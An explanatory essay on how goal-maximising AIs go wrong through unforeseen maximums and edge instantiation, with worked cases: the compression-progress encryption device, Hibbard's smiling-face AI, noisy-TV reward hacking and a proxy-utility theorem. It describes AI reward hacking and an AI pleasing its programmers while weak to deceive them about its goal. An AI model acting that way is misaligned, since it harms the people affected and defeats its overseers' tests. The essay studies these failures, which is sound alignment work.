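# Edge instantiation, unforeseen maximums and the behaviourist genie: how a literal goal goes wrong and whether an AI that does not model minds would avoid it

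## Goals, optimisers and genies: the background

Edge instantiation and unforeseen maximums are two related ways an artificial agent could carry out a goal exactly as its designers wrote it and still produce something they would have immediately rejected. In both, the agent searches for the option that scores best on the written goal, and that option turns out to be a bad one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named both failures. Most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from pages he wrote in 2015 and 2016 for Arbital, a website of collaborative explanations. The AI Alignment Forum keeps a copy of one of these pages, *Complexity of value*, last updated in April 2016. Yudkowsky was writing about hypothetical AIs able to search far more options than their makers can, and he argued mostly by thought experiment.

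He considered a design called the behaviourist genie, an AI that carries out limited orders and whose makers keep it from modelling minds in any detail. Whether it would avoid these failures depends on whether they occur only with ambitious goals, such as making people happy, or also with modest orders, such as painting some cars.

### Scores, plans and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that has one prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Plans rarely have certain results, so the agent also needs a way to score a plan. It takes each outcome the plan might lead to, multiplies that outcome's number by its probability, and adds up the products. The sum is the plan's expected utility. For a plan π with possible outcomes o,

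E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) × U(o).

A maximiser is an agent that picks the plan for which this sum is highest.

Suppose a courier firm gives its morning round to an AI whose utility function is the number of parcels delivered by noon, and the AI has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | What may happen | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Side streets | 80 parcels for certain | 80 |
| Ring road | 100 parcels with probability 0.9; 20 parcels with probability 0.1, if there is a jam | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 |
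| Along the pavement | 100 parcels with probability 0.97; none with probability 0.03, if the police stop the van | 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 0 = 97 |

A maximiser delivering parcels drives along the pavement because its utility function does not include pedestrians, and the police matter only as a three per cent chance of losing the parcels. Its arithmetic is correct, and it has not misread the order.

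The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and sets out four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Alignment theorists use the theory partly because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences satisfy four consistency axioms always chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem does not specify which function that is, or whether any given machine satisfies the axioms. The maximiser is therefore an idealisation, and it is more useful for describing systems that search hard for high scores.

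### Value identification and two ways to fail at it

The courier firm has run into a small case of the value identification problem, which is how to specify to an AI which outcomes people want and which they do not. Arbital's *Value identification problem* covers several different difficulties. For example, an order for a strawberry has to rule out a plastic one. An AI that learns "cure cancer" from webcam pictures of healthy patients has only patterns of pixels to learn from, but its goal has to be about the patients themselves. Unforeseen maximums and edge instantiation can arise even after a designer has solved these problems, as in the courier example, where the AI already knows what a parcel is.

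An unforeseen maximum is an option that scores higher on the stated goal than any option the designer considered, but is much worse by the designer's own standards. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, the designer makes the error in reasoning before anyone switches the AI on. The courier's manager considers the side streets and the ring road, sees that the ring road gets more parcels delivered, is content with that, and concludes that an AI that maximises parcels would be good to own. The AI then searches a larger set of routes. If it found a forgotten back lane that scored 97 and bothered nobody, this would not be an unforeseen maximum, because the manager would be surprised but pleased.

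Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be an extreme and unnatural instance of what the designer asked for, sometimes hardly an instance at all (Arbital, *Edge instantiation*). Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, traced this tendency to the variables that an objective leaves out, which an optimiser will often set to extreme values.

Yudkowsky classed edge instantiation as a special case of the unforeseen maximum, and a reader of Arbital asked in the comments whether the two were distinct at all. They are distinct because an unforeseen maximum is only a mismatch between the options the designer thought of and those the AI can reach, which implies nothing about what sort of option the designer missed. Edge instantiation adds that the missed option is likely to be strange and extreme. This makes the goal harder to patch. A patient designer could find and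 forbid the bad options if they were scattered at random, but if the maximum keeps falling at an edge, forbidding one extreme option leads the AI to another, often a near copy, which Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy.

Both failures fall under an older term, perverse instantiation, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for an AI that meets the terms of its goal in a way its programmers did not intend. The idea is far older than computers. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for a reading group on the book, mentions King Midas and the genies of folklore, and traces the idea's application to AI back at least to the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. She also gives Bostrom's reply to the most natural objection, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would surely know what its programmers meant. Bostrom answers that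 it would know, but its goal would still be what they wrote.

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's terms do not match exactly. Bostrom describes an AI that has made its ten paperclips but keeps consuming resources to become surer of the count, and he puts this in a separate category, infrastructure profusion. Yudkowsky classes very similar behaviour as edge instantiation.

Bostrom's definition also depends heavily on what the programmers intended. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, objects that this makes it too broad, because people use AI largely to find solutions they had not thought of. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, for example, the program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in ten thousand times. Its programmers had not intended that move, but nobody would call it perverse. The objection is fair against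 Bostrom's wording but has much less force against the unforeseen maximum, where the test is whether the option is bad by the designer's own standards. A strange legal move that helps win the game passes that test because the designer wants the program to win. However, this answer relies heavily on the designer's standards, which the designer may be unable to write down.

### Two premises

The orthogonality thesis is the usual explanation for why a very capable AI would not simply notice that nobody wants vans on the pavement, and stop. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) held that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, places almost no restriction on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allowed for exceptions: a very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently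 wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the claim with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People who accepted would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would remember to eat in the meantime. An agent whose goal is paperclips could reason the same way without being paid. Becoming smarter would not lead it to drop the goal, since it would judge any change to itself by the number of paperclips that followed.

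The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. It does not imply that anyone will build a paperclip maximiser, or that every method of building AI could produce one. It also does not require morality to be a matter of taste. Bostrom points out that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the thesis. An Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes him, *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, grants that the thesis might be true but argues that effective altruists should not be nearly certain of it.

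Grace quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as a sceptic about AI catastrophe, yet his claim that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" is very nearly the orthogonality thesis. He infers from it that clever machines need have no wish to dominate anybody. That may well be right, but the van on the pavement is dangerous without any such wish, because it has a reason to deliver parcels and no reason to avoid pedestrians.

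If the thesis were false in a strong sense, so that any sufficiently capable agent came to want what is right, a badly written goal would do no lasting harm, because the AI would stop pursuing it. If the thesis is false only for certain designs, the worry still applies to all the others, and a designer would need to know which kind they were building.

The second premise, complexity of value, is that the right goal is hard to write. Orthogonality alone would not make the designer's job hard, because the right goal could still be easy to write. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the premise in terms of algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that would generate a thing. Specifying an AI's preferences fully enough for it to do acceptably well without consulting people further would take a large amount of information. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a list by the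 philosopher William Frankena of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

Dropping a value from such a list because it is a means to another, as freedom may be to happiness, is risky. A weak happiness maximiser might give people a little more freedom if it had no other way to make them happier. A powerful one could make a large number of brains and fix each at maximum happiness, and freedom would then contribute nothing. Yudkowsky argues more generally that reducing one value to another tends to work only until somebody looks for another way of getting the second value.

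A related claim, fragility of value, is that pursuing a goal that captures most of what people care about may achieve far less than most of the value. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which does not connect the caller to someone almost the same as the friend they wanted.

The evidence that human value can't be reduced to something simple is mainly the length of lists like Frankena's and the poor record of attempts to find a single principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's pleasure. Yudkowsky adds that most long strings of data have no shorter description. That is true of strings picked at random, but human values are not a random string, so the argument lends less support than it seems to. The premise is plausible, but Yudkowsky concedes that there is no central demonstration that every simple proposal must fail.

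If complexity of value were false, a designer could write down everything people care about in about a page of code. Maximisers would still go to extremes, but people would welcome the extremes because the code would already account for every drawback. The premise that value is complex concerns only goals that someone writes down once and for all. It does not rule out an AI that learns what people want by asking them or by predicting what they would say.

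### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

How much of human value an AI's goal has to contain depends on what the AI is meant to do. Bostrom sorted advanced AIs partly by what they do for their users. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly pursuing very long-term aims. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, reports that Bostrom did not think these types were so obviously ordered from safe to dangerous. The difference between a genie and a sovereign is small, each type could more or less do the work of the others, and an obedient machine may make the outcome depend entirely on the one person who gives the orders.

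Yudkowsky was more hopeful about genies. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) gives several reasons why a genie with limited tasks might be easier to make safe than a sovereign:

- It can put questions to its user before and during the job.
- A limited task calls for limited power, so its makers need not let it improve itself without end.
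- The task comes to an end, provided that extra effort beyond a certain point earns no higher score.
- Describing a safe way to cure cancer, hard as that is, might take much less than describing everything people value.

He claimed an improvement from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie also has a new drawback, since the people who command it face temptation for as long as they use it, whereas with a sovereign the temptation falls mainly on those who build it. He advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, because people who start from small tasks tend to overlook problems that those tasks still contain.

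That advice seems sound, because a genie asks its user about a doubtful case only if it recognises the case as doubtful. Grace makes a similar point about genies that describe their plans in advance. If such a genie is wrong about the user's values and does not know how, it cannot tell which details of the plan the user needs to hear. On unforeseen maximums, Arbital claims only that limited tasks might reduce them.

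The behaviourist genie is a type of task-limited AI that understands the material world deeply but human minds very little. In a comment under his page on complexity of value, Yudkowsky wrote that building one would avert edge instantiation, unforeseen maximums and the rest of the value identification problem if people were unsure only about humanity's long-term future and had simple, robust ways to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones when giving it a simple-seeming order. If even an order to paint all the cars pink could go badly wrong, much of the problem would remain.

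The argument over that condition relies on a few cases. In two of them, the AI has an open-ended goal, to compress what it observes or to produce smiles. In three others, it is given what looks like a simple task, to fill a cauldron, paint all cars pink, or pause when asked. Another case, coding agents graded by automated tests, is the only one researchers can observe in practice. The two designs that might handle such cases are a genie that predicts what its user would say about a plan and the behaviourist genie, which must work without that prediction.

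## An AI rewarded for compressing what it observes

On 3 October 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He argued that a single principle, progress in compressing data, lies behind curiosity, art, science, music and humour. The New Atlantis (2009) live-blogged the talk. Schmidhuber said a robot in a dark room has nothing to discover, because what it sees compresses completely and never changes. Music gives the robot more bits and more to learn about compressing them. He compared caricature to science because a good caricaturist finds the few lines that capture a famous face.

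According to Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral utility function for an AI was gain in compressing sensory data, which he expected to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI would gain more compression by building a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. He told the story again in a 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed in *AI Alignment* by MIRI, the institute he co-founded.

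Both accounts of the exchange are Yudkowsky's, and Schmidhuber's papers claim less. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) combines the curiosity reward with an external reward for the agent's task, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies most directly to an AI whose only goal is compression progress. Adding an external reward would help only if the curiosity reward stayed small by comparison, and the device can make the curiosity reward very large.

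### Schmidhuber's formula

Compressing a record means replacing it with a shorter description from which the record can be reproduced. Newton's law of gravity lets us compress records of falling apples, because anyone who knows the law can calculate most of each fall and needs to store only the details the law doesn't determine.

Schmidhuber's agent keeps its entire history h of actions and observations, along with a program p, the compressor, that reproduces the history. The cost C(p, h) is, in the simplest version, the length of p in bits. The curiosity reward is the reduction in cost when the compressor improves:

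r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

The first term is the compressed size of everything observed so far under the old compressor, and the second is the compressed size of the same history under the new one. The agent is rewarded only for the improvement, so a song it knows by heart earns nothing, however short its description has become.

In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious agents in proportion to their prediction errors, assuming that a predictor with large errors would go on to reduce them. That assumption fails when an agent observes a source of randomness, because the errors stay large forever. So in 1991 he began to reward the predictor's improvement instead.

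Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, says that neither staying in the dark nor watching a screen of white noise should be rewarded. The formula gives that result. A million bits of noise take about a million bits to encode with either the old compressor or the new one, and a million bits of darkness take almost none with either, so the difference is essentially zero in both cases.

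### The encryption device

Yudkowsky's device gets past this safeguard because its output takes many bits to store at first and few afterwards. Suppose it encrypts a million ones with a 256-bit key and shows the AI the result. Without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish a good cipher's output from noise, so the compressor has to store all million bits. Then the device displays the key. The AI can now replace the stored bits with the key and a short instruction to encrypt a million ones, which takes perhaps 300 bits if the compressor already contains the cipher. The reward is about 999,700 bits, and the device repeats the process with a new key.

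For comparison, suppose the AI discovers the law of gravity. Its camera has logged the height of a falling apple a hundred times, as 16-bit numbers, which takes 1,600 bits. With the law, the AI needs 32 bits for the starting height and speed and, say, 4 bits per reading for measurement error. That makes 432 bits, a saving of 1,168 bits per fall. If the AI has already recorded 10,000 falls, its reward for discovering the law is about 11.7 million bits. This overstates the gain, because a compressor without the law would already have exploited the similarity between neighbouring readings. The AI gets as much reward from twelve of the device's keys, which takes two minutes at 100,000 bits a second, Schmidhuber's rough figure for the human sensory stream.

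A law also earns the AI a reward only once. When the next apple falls, the old and new compressors both contain the law, so there is no improvement to reward. The device can keep generating rewards, because each new key produces another million bits that the AI cannot compress until the key is revealed. Schmidhuber expects his agent to lose interest in data that experience suggests will remain incompressible, but after a few rounds the AI has learned that the key always arrives.

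The AI could not do much better with the same sensors. No compressor can save more bits than the raw record contained, so the total reward can't exceed the number of bits received, and the device collects about 99.97 per cent of that maximum. The main way left to raise the score is to take in more bits per second, which gives the AI a reason to build more sensors and more devices.

Schmidhuber could reply that a key is only more data and does not improve the compressor. That would be right for a compressor that already tested every incoming string as a possible key, since its old and new versions would compress the final history equally well. The reply fails under his simplest measure, where p is the program that reproduces the history, because replacing a million stored bits with a key makes p shorter. A designer could adopt a measure that gives no reward for keys, but would then need to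 know what scores highest under that measure.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines a nearly identical case, credited to Steve Rayhawk. An agent generates 2^n random-looking bits from an n-bit seed it has not yet seen, stores them, and then looks at the seed. Its compressed history shrinks from about 2^n bits to about n, and the agent can make this gain as large as it likes by choosing a larger n.

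Looks found that the trick depends on how the agent counts computing time. If time doesn't count and the compressor may be almost any program, the agent gains nothing from the seed, because a short program could try every seed until one matched the start of the sequence. Schmidhuber also offers a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Under that measure, the gain from an n-bit key is only about log n, so a 256-bit key would save around eight bits instead of nearly a million. But for either way of counting to prevent the trick, the agent would need a compressor that can search all of the roughly 10^77 keys. Looks points out that Schmidhuber designed the principle for agents with limited computing power, which are the agents the trick works on.

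He suggests weighting the data in advance, so that the AI is rewarded for progress in compressing books or human faces but not pseudorandom strings. He thinks human curiosity already has such weights, which would explain why most people would find the seed trick very dull. The repair is plausible, but it requires somebody to write down what is worth compressing, and most of the proposal's appeal was that a simple goal would make that unnecessary.

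### The general form of the mistake

Arbital generalises from this case to a schema with two sets of options and two standards. A policy, written π, is a complete plan of action.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Schmidhuber's case |
|---|---|---|
| U | The goal given to the AI | Gain in compression of sensory data |
| V | The designer's own standard of a good result | Knowledge, beauty and whatever else he values |
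| Π_N | The policies the designer considers | Various ways of learning and creating |
| Π_M | The policies the AI can find and carry out | All of those, and the encryption device |
| π₁ | The best policy under U in the designer's set | Do art and science |
| π₀ | The best policy under U in the AI's set | Build the device and keep changing the key |

An unforeseen maximum occurs when three conditions hold, which a copy of the page on LessWrong writes out roughly as follows:

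argmax over π in Π_N of E[U | π] = π₁

argmax over π in Π_M of E[U | π] = π₀

E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

Here "argmax" means the policy with the highest expected score, and ≪ means "is much less than". The designer's reasoning in the first line may be sound. The error is to assume that the highest-scoring policy in a small set also scores highest in a larger set that contains it.

The argument holds even if the device is not the true maximum, although Yudkowsky says in his Stanford talk that it was. A maximiser will not choose art and science if any available policy scores higher under U. The third line needs separate support, since a surprising option may be as harmless as the courier's back lane. A device that produces keys and strings of ones is clearly worth much less than a body of science. The harm depends on how powerful the AI is. A laboratory program would waste electricity, whereas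 a very powerful AI might divert resources that people need into sensors and ciphers.

### Why a designer misses the device

Schmidhuber's papers give many examples of scientists and artists making compression progress. These support the claim that art and science score well under U, but a maximiser does whatever scores best. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* lists confusing the helpful with the optimal among several reasons why people overlook higher-scoring options. Someone may picture the AI as wanting only as much compression progress as art and science supply, in the way a person wants a hobby.

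Another reason is that people search for plans they would like. Someone trying to open a stuck jar does not consider dynamite. Yudkowsky notes that this explanation may prove too much, since chess players can find moves that are good for their opponents and bad for themselves. He suggests that taking the opponent's view requires a deliberate step, which people may skip when they feel warmly towards the AI they are imagining. Even those who take the step may picture only familiar motives, such as wanting to win or hating people, because their ancestors never dealt with a creature that wanted to be shown encryption keys.

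Some people also resist the strange option after hearing it. Yudkowsky compares them to an employee who wants a raise and tells the boss that it would make the project more efficient. The employee looks for arguments that the plan he prefers serves the boss's goal, and treats a better plan as a rival. Yudkowsky adds that criticising the choice of a value such as freedom as an AI's only goal can sound like criticising freedom itself.

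He calls all this psychologising, and he offers anecdotes rather than the experiments a psychologist would want. The most convincing explanation is the confusion of helpful with optimal, because we can see it in the structure of the argument without a theory of anyone's mind. The schema doesn't depend on any of these explanations, since an AI that searches more policies than its designer can find an option the designer missed, even if the designer searched without bias.

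### Why a test can miss it too

A cautious designer who doubts he has foreseen every outcome might build a small version first. Suppose that during development the AI can reach only the policies in Π_L, a subset of Π_M that does not contain π₀. A small curious robot cannot write a cipher, so it does best by pushing objects about and learning how they move. Its testers see the exploration they hoped for. When the AI becomes more capable, it can reach π₀ and its behaviour changes, although its goal has stayed the same.

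Yudkowsky calls this a context disaster. It has the same mathematical form as an unforeseen maximum, with "what the AI could do during development" in place of "what the designer thought of". The two can occur separately, because a context disaster can also affect a goal that an AI learned in training, for which no designer ever imagined a maximum. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, he compares the tests to drawing balls from one barrel, and a more capable AI to a second barrel. Draws from the first barrel, however many, give no statistical guarantee about the second.

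The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because testers can make some options available to a weak system. They could build the encryption device themselves and put it in the robot's room, though they would have to think of the device first.

### Agents that watched television

Even a weak agent could easily reach one strange option, so researchers did not have to wait for a capable AI to see it. In this "noisy TV" problem, an agent rewarded for surprise finds a source of endless surprise and stays there. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to Schmidhuber's own work of 1991. Interest in prediction error as a reward revived in 2017.

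Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The reward was the squared error in predicting features of the next observation. With one way of encoding the images, the curious agent collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, although it was not trained on points. In *Breakout*, knocking out bricks makes new patterns that are hard to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar opening screen, so an agent seeking surprise tries to stay alive.

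The researchers then put a television in a maze and let the agent control it, so the agent could produce unpredictable images at any time without exploring. Learning slowed drastically, though some runs still converged. Adding the television was enough to separate curiosity from good play, but a designer who had watched only the Atari games might have concluded that the two go together.

Later methods mostly changed what counts as interesting:

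- Random network distillation has the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for each state, which takes the unpredictable step from one state to the next out of the reward.
- RIDE, one of the methods surveyed in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), rewards actions that change the agent's state a great deal, with a discount that keeps it from lingering among the same few states.
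- Learning Progress Monitoring, the method of *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), rewards improvement in the agent's model, which is close to Schmidhuber's idea of 1991.

A small experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how much it can help to reward an agent for improving its predictions. The agent moves around a grid of 900 cells, half of them predictable and half showing a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for prediction error had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells. That is close to the error of about 7.07 that even a perfect model would have on the random cells, so the agent seems to have learned almost nothing about the predictable ones. An agent rewarded for improvement reduced its error on the predictable cells to 2.94.

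Some more theoretical agents seek information gain, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as the agent's uncertainty about its environment before an observation minus its uncertainty afterwards. In a demonstration in *AIXIjs* (2017), two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched a source of noise next to their starting point, while an agent that sought information gain ignored it. This reward would also make the encryption device much less attractive, because an ideal agent that knew how the device worked could learn only the key, and so would gain at most 256 bits from each round.

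An agent that ignores noise can still be drawn to other endless sources of novelty. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the original television-watching as reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task. It then considers a reward that would lead an agent to ignore a television flipping at random between a few preset images, but could keep it watching forever if the television kept showing new ones. That second television is more like Yudkowsky's device, which also never runs out of new material. The grid-world agents that learned to ignore noise had no cipher available, so their success is weak evidence about what a more capable agent with the same reward would do.

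## An AI told to produce smiles

Schmidhuber's goal did not mention people, so an AI could score well on it while ignoring them. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a goal that looks safer because it is about human happiness. He and Yudkowsky argued about it for years, and the standard example of edge instantiation, an AI that fills the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces, comes from that argument.

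### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He preferred to give machines values that would guide what they learned to do. Engineers would begin with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the finished recogniser into a more intelligent machine, where it would give positive reward when people are happy and negative reward when they are unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and would value those predictions.

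Arbital shortens this to a goal of making humans smile, but Hibbard asked for more than that. He also saw some of the danger, and warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine might then be rewarded for letting unhappy people die. He wanted the machine to be like a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed.

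### Mannequins and smiley faces

Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the goal, and that the AI would appear to work until it was able to replace people with them. Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that an intelligent mind would not settle for the bare signals, but would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, food, shelter, freedom, useful work and friends. A baby, he argued, starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, and learns to connect them to a rich set of values about its mother. He added that he values the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet never thinks of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

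The analogy is imperfect because Hibbard wants his wife around for reasons other than the signals she gives. An AI that valued only the signals would use its model of the world to predict what produces them. It would predict that friends and freedom make people smile, but also that mannequins could provide the same signals with fewer resources.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book that Bostrom was helping to edit. In it he asked whether Hibbard's AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In an email of 5 June headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that such pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's assumptions were contradictory because they required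 an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky gave his full reply in a 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*. He distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as a person would. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a drawing of a smiley, because the pixels differ. But the pixels alone don't determine whether both count as smiles. The people who label the training pictures decide that, and their labels cover only those pictures.

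An enormous number of rules can fit the same set of labels. A black-and-white image of four pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways of sorting those forms into smiles and non-smiles. After someone has labelled ten of the forms, 2^6, or 64, of the rules still fit every label but differ on the other six. An image 256 pixels on a side can take 2^65536 forms. Yudkowsky imagines a training set with three human smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative examples. Both a rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also accepts molecular smileys fit this set.

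Hibbard's best reply came in a later email, on 15 June 2006. He pointed out that people face the same shortage of examples and still agree about most new cases well enough to understand each other. An AI rewarded for agreeing with the human consensus would learn to classify as people do, and people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human. He had also changed his design in a 2004 paper, replacing the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning and is rewarded when people agree with it.

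Hibbard has the stronger argument about recognition. Counting the rules that fit the data proves that the data alone cannot determine which rule a learner adopts. But every successful learner has some way of choosing, and a capable AI could learn how people choose. Whether language models have already learned this matters most for a genie that predicts what its user would say.

However, Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on the AI misrecognising smiles. Even if its concept of a smile covered exactly the human facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, Yudkowsky argues, a powerful enough AI would take a human face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start copying it. He thought the 2004 design would lead the AI to mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes. Hibbard could reply that people would not agree to call this happiness, but then the AI would need a reason to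 care about the agreement of actual people rather than whatever its recogniser accepts as agreement.

### Why the smiles get smaller

Suppose the AI has a mass M of matter and each smile takes up a mass s. The number of smiles is

N = M / s.

Making each smile smaller always raises N, so there is no comfortable middle size at which the count peaks. The maximum lies at the smallest s that the AI's goal still counts as a smile. For one tonne of matter the counts are roughly these:

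| What counts as a smile | Mass of each | Smiles per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| A smiling person | 70 kg | 14 |
| A passport photograph | 1 g | 1 million |
| A smiley made of 10,000 carbon atoms | 2 × 10^-22 kg | 5 × 10^24 |

Switching from people to molecules would multiply the number of smiles the AI could produce by about 3.5 × 10^23, while doubling its matter would only double the number.

The accurate recogniser that Hibbard promised would rule out the last two rows. That would be an improvement, but it would only raise the smallest permitted s. The AI would then look for whatever took the fewest resources and still counted as a smiling person, which might be a face with just enough tissue to keep it alive.

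A designer who forbids bad options one at a time runs into the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which the AI switches to the most similar option that is still allowed. Suppose the rule is that a smile must be as wide and as tall as a human face. The rule does not limit thickness, so the AI makes the smiles from plastic film one micrometre thick. A face-sized piece weighs about 30 milligrams, so a tonne of plastic yields about 33 million of them. Arbital hypothesises that most simple patches would fail in this way, but does not claim that the problem is unsolvable.

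Ambiguity would do much less harm without maximisation. If a thousand plans counted as producing smiles, from comedy to better dentistry, and one of them was to make molecular smileys, an AI that picked at random would choose that plan once in a thousand times. A maximiser would choose it every time because it scores highest. Wording that allowed another thousand harmless plans would halve the random picker's risk without changing the maximiser's choice.

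A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that while the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, and that those few smiles add almost nothing to the total it could produce later. A far-sighted AI would therefore please its programmers mainly to deceive them about its goal.

In the email of 15 June, Hibbard proposed to fix the counting problem by having the AI combine people's happiness in some way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to increase their number. It would also score people who have died as maximally unhappy, so that killing miserable people would not help. Averaging removes the advantage of adding people who are only as happy as the present average, but it still favours adding happier ones. If eight billion people average 6 out of 10, and the AI adds eight trillion small, contented beings who count as people and score 10, the average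 rises to 9.996.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded that his AI would go to a different extreme, maximising its reward by modifying humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but called it moot now that he had admitted what he considered the true error. The two failures are similar, though, because in both the AI makes its goal easier to achieve, either by shrinking the smiles or by removing whatever makes people hard to satisfy.

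### Variables that the goal leaves out

Russell wrote that when an optimiser sets n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, he warned, they may find the solution highly undesirable. In the smile example, the AI's objective depends on the number of faces but not on their size. In another example, from Arbital, an AI that made people as safe as possible would reduce their freedom to zero.

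Russell's "often" is an important qualification, because a variable that the goal leaves out goes to an extreme when moving it helps the goal, usually because both draw on the same resource. A large smile uses matter that could have gone into more smiles. The colour of the faces may use nothing the AI needs, in which case the AI has no reason to push it to an extreme. The wiki of AI Impacts, a research group, reproduces Russell's remark and the points leading up to it, including that a sufficiently capable system will try to acquire resources for its task. In the formula, the AI would raise M while lowering s.

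Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about when such neglect is ruinous. They made four main assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them.
- The attributes compete. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 marks which states s are feasible, and C also rises with each attribute, so having more of one leaves less room for the others.
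- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- A robot receives a fixed proxy, a substitute utility function, that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot keeps improving the proxy towards its best feasible value.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could score higher by slightly lowering an ignored attribute to raise one in the proxy.

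That need not be a disaster, because the floor might be comfortable. The main theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss, which means that for every incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, the person ends up at or below that level once the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (here, closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction has to make it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it takes, are typically enough to meet the condition.

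Suppose people value two things, in amounts a and b, with true value V = ln a + ln b. The budget is a + b = 10, b cannot fall below 0.001, and the robot's proxy is ln a. Logarithms require positive amounts, so this floor near zero stands in for the very low floor in the theorem. The robot starts with a = 1.

| a | b | Proxy, ln a | True value, ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
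| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

Up to the even split, the robot does good work, and anyone who stopped watching there would think the proxy was excellent. Most of the damage comes between the last two rows, where the proxy gains 0.01 and the true value falls by about 4.6.

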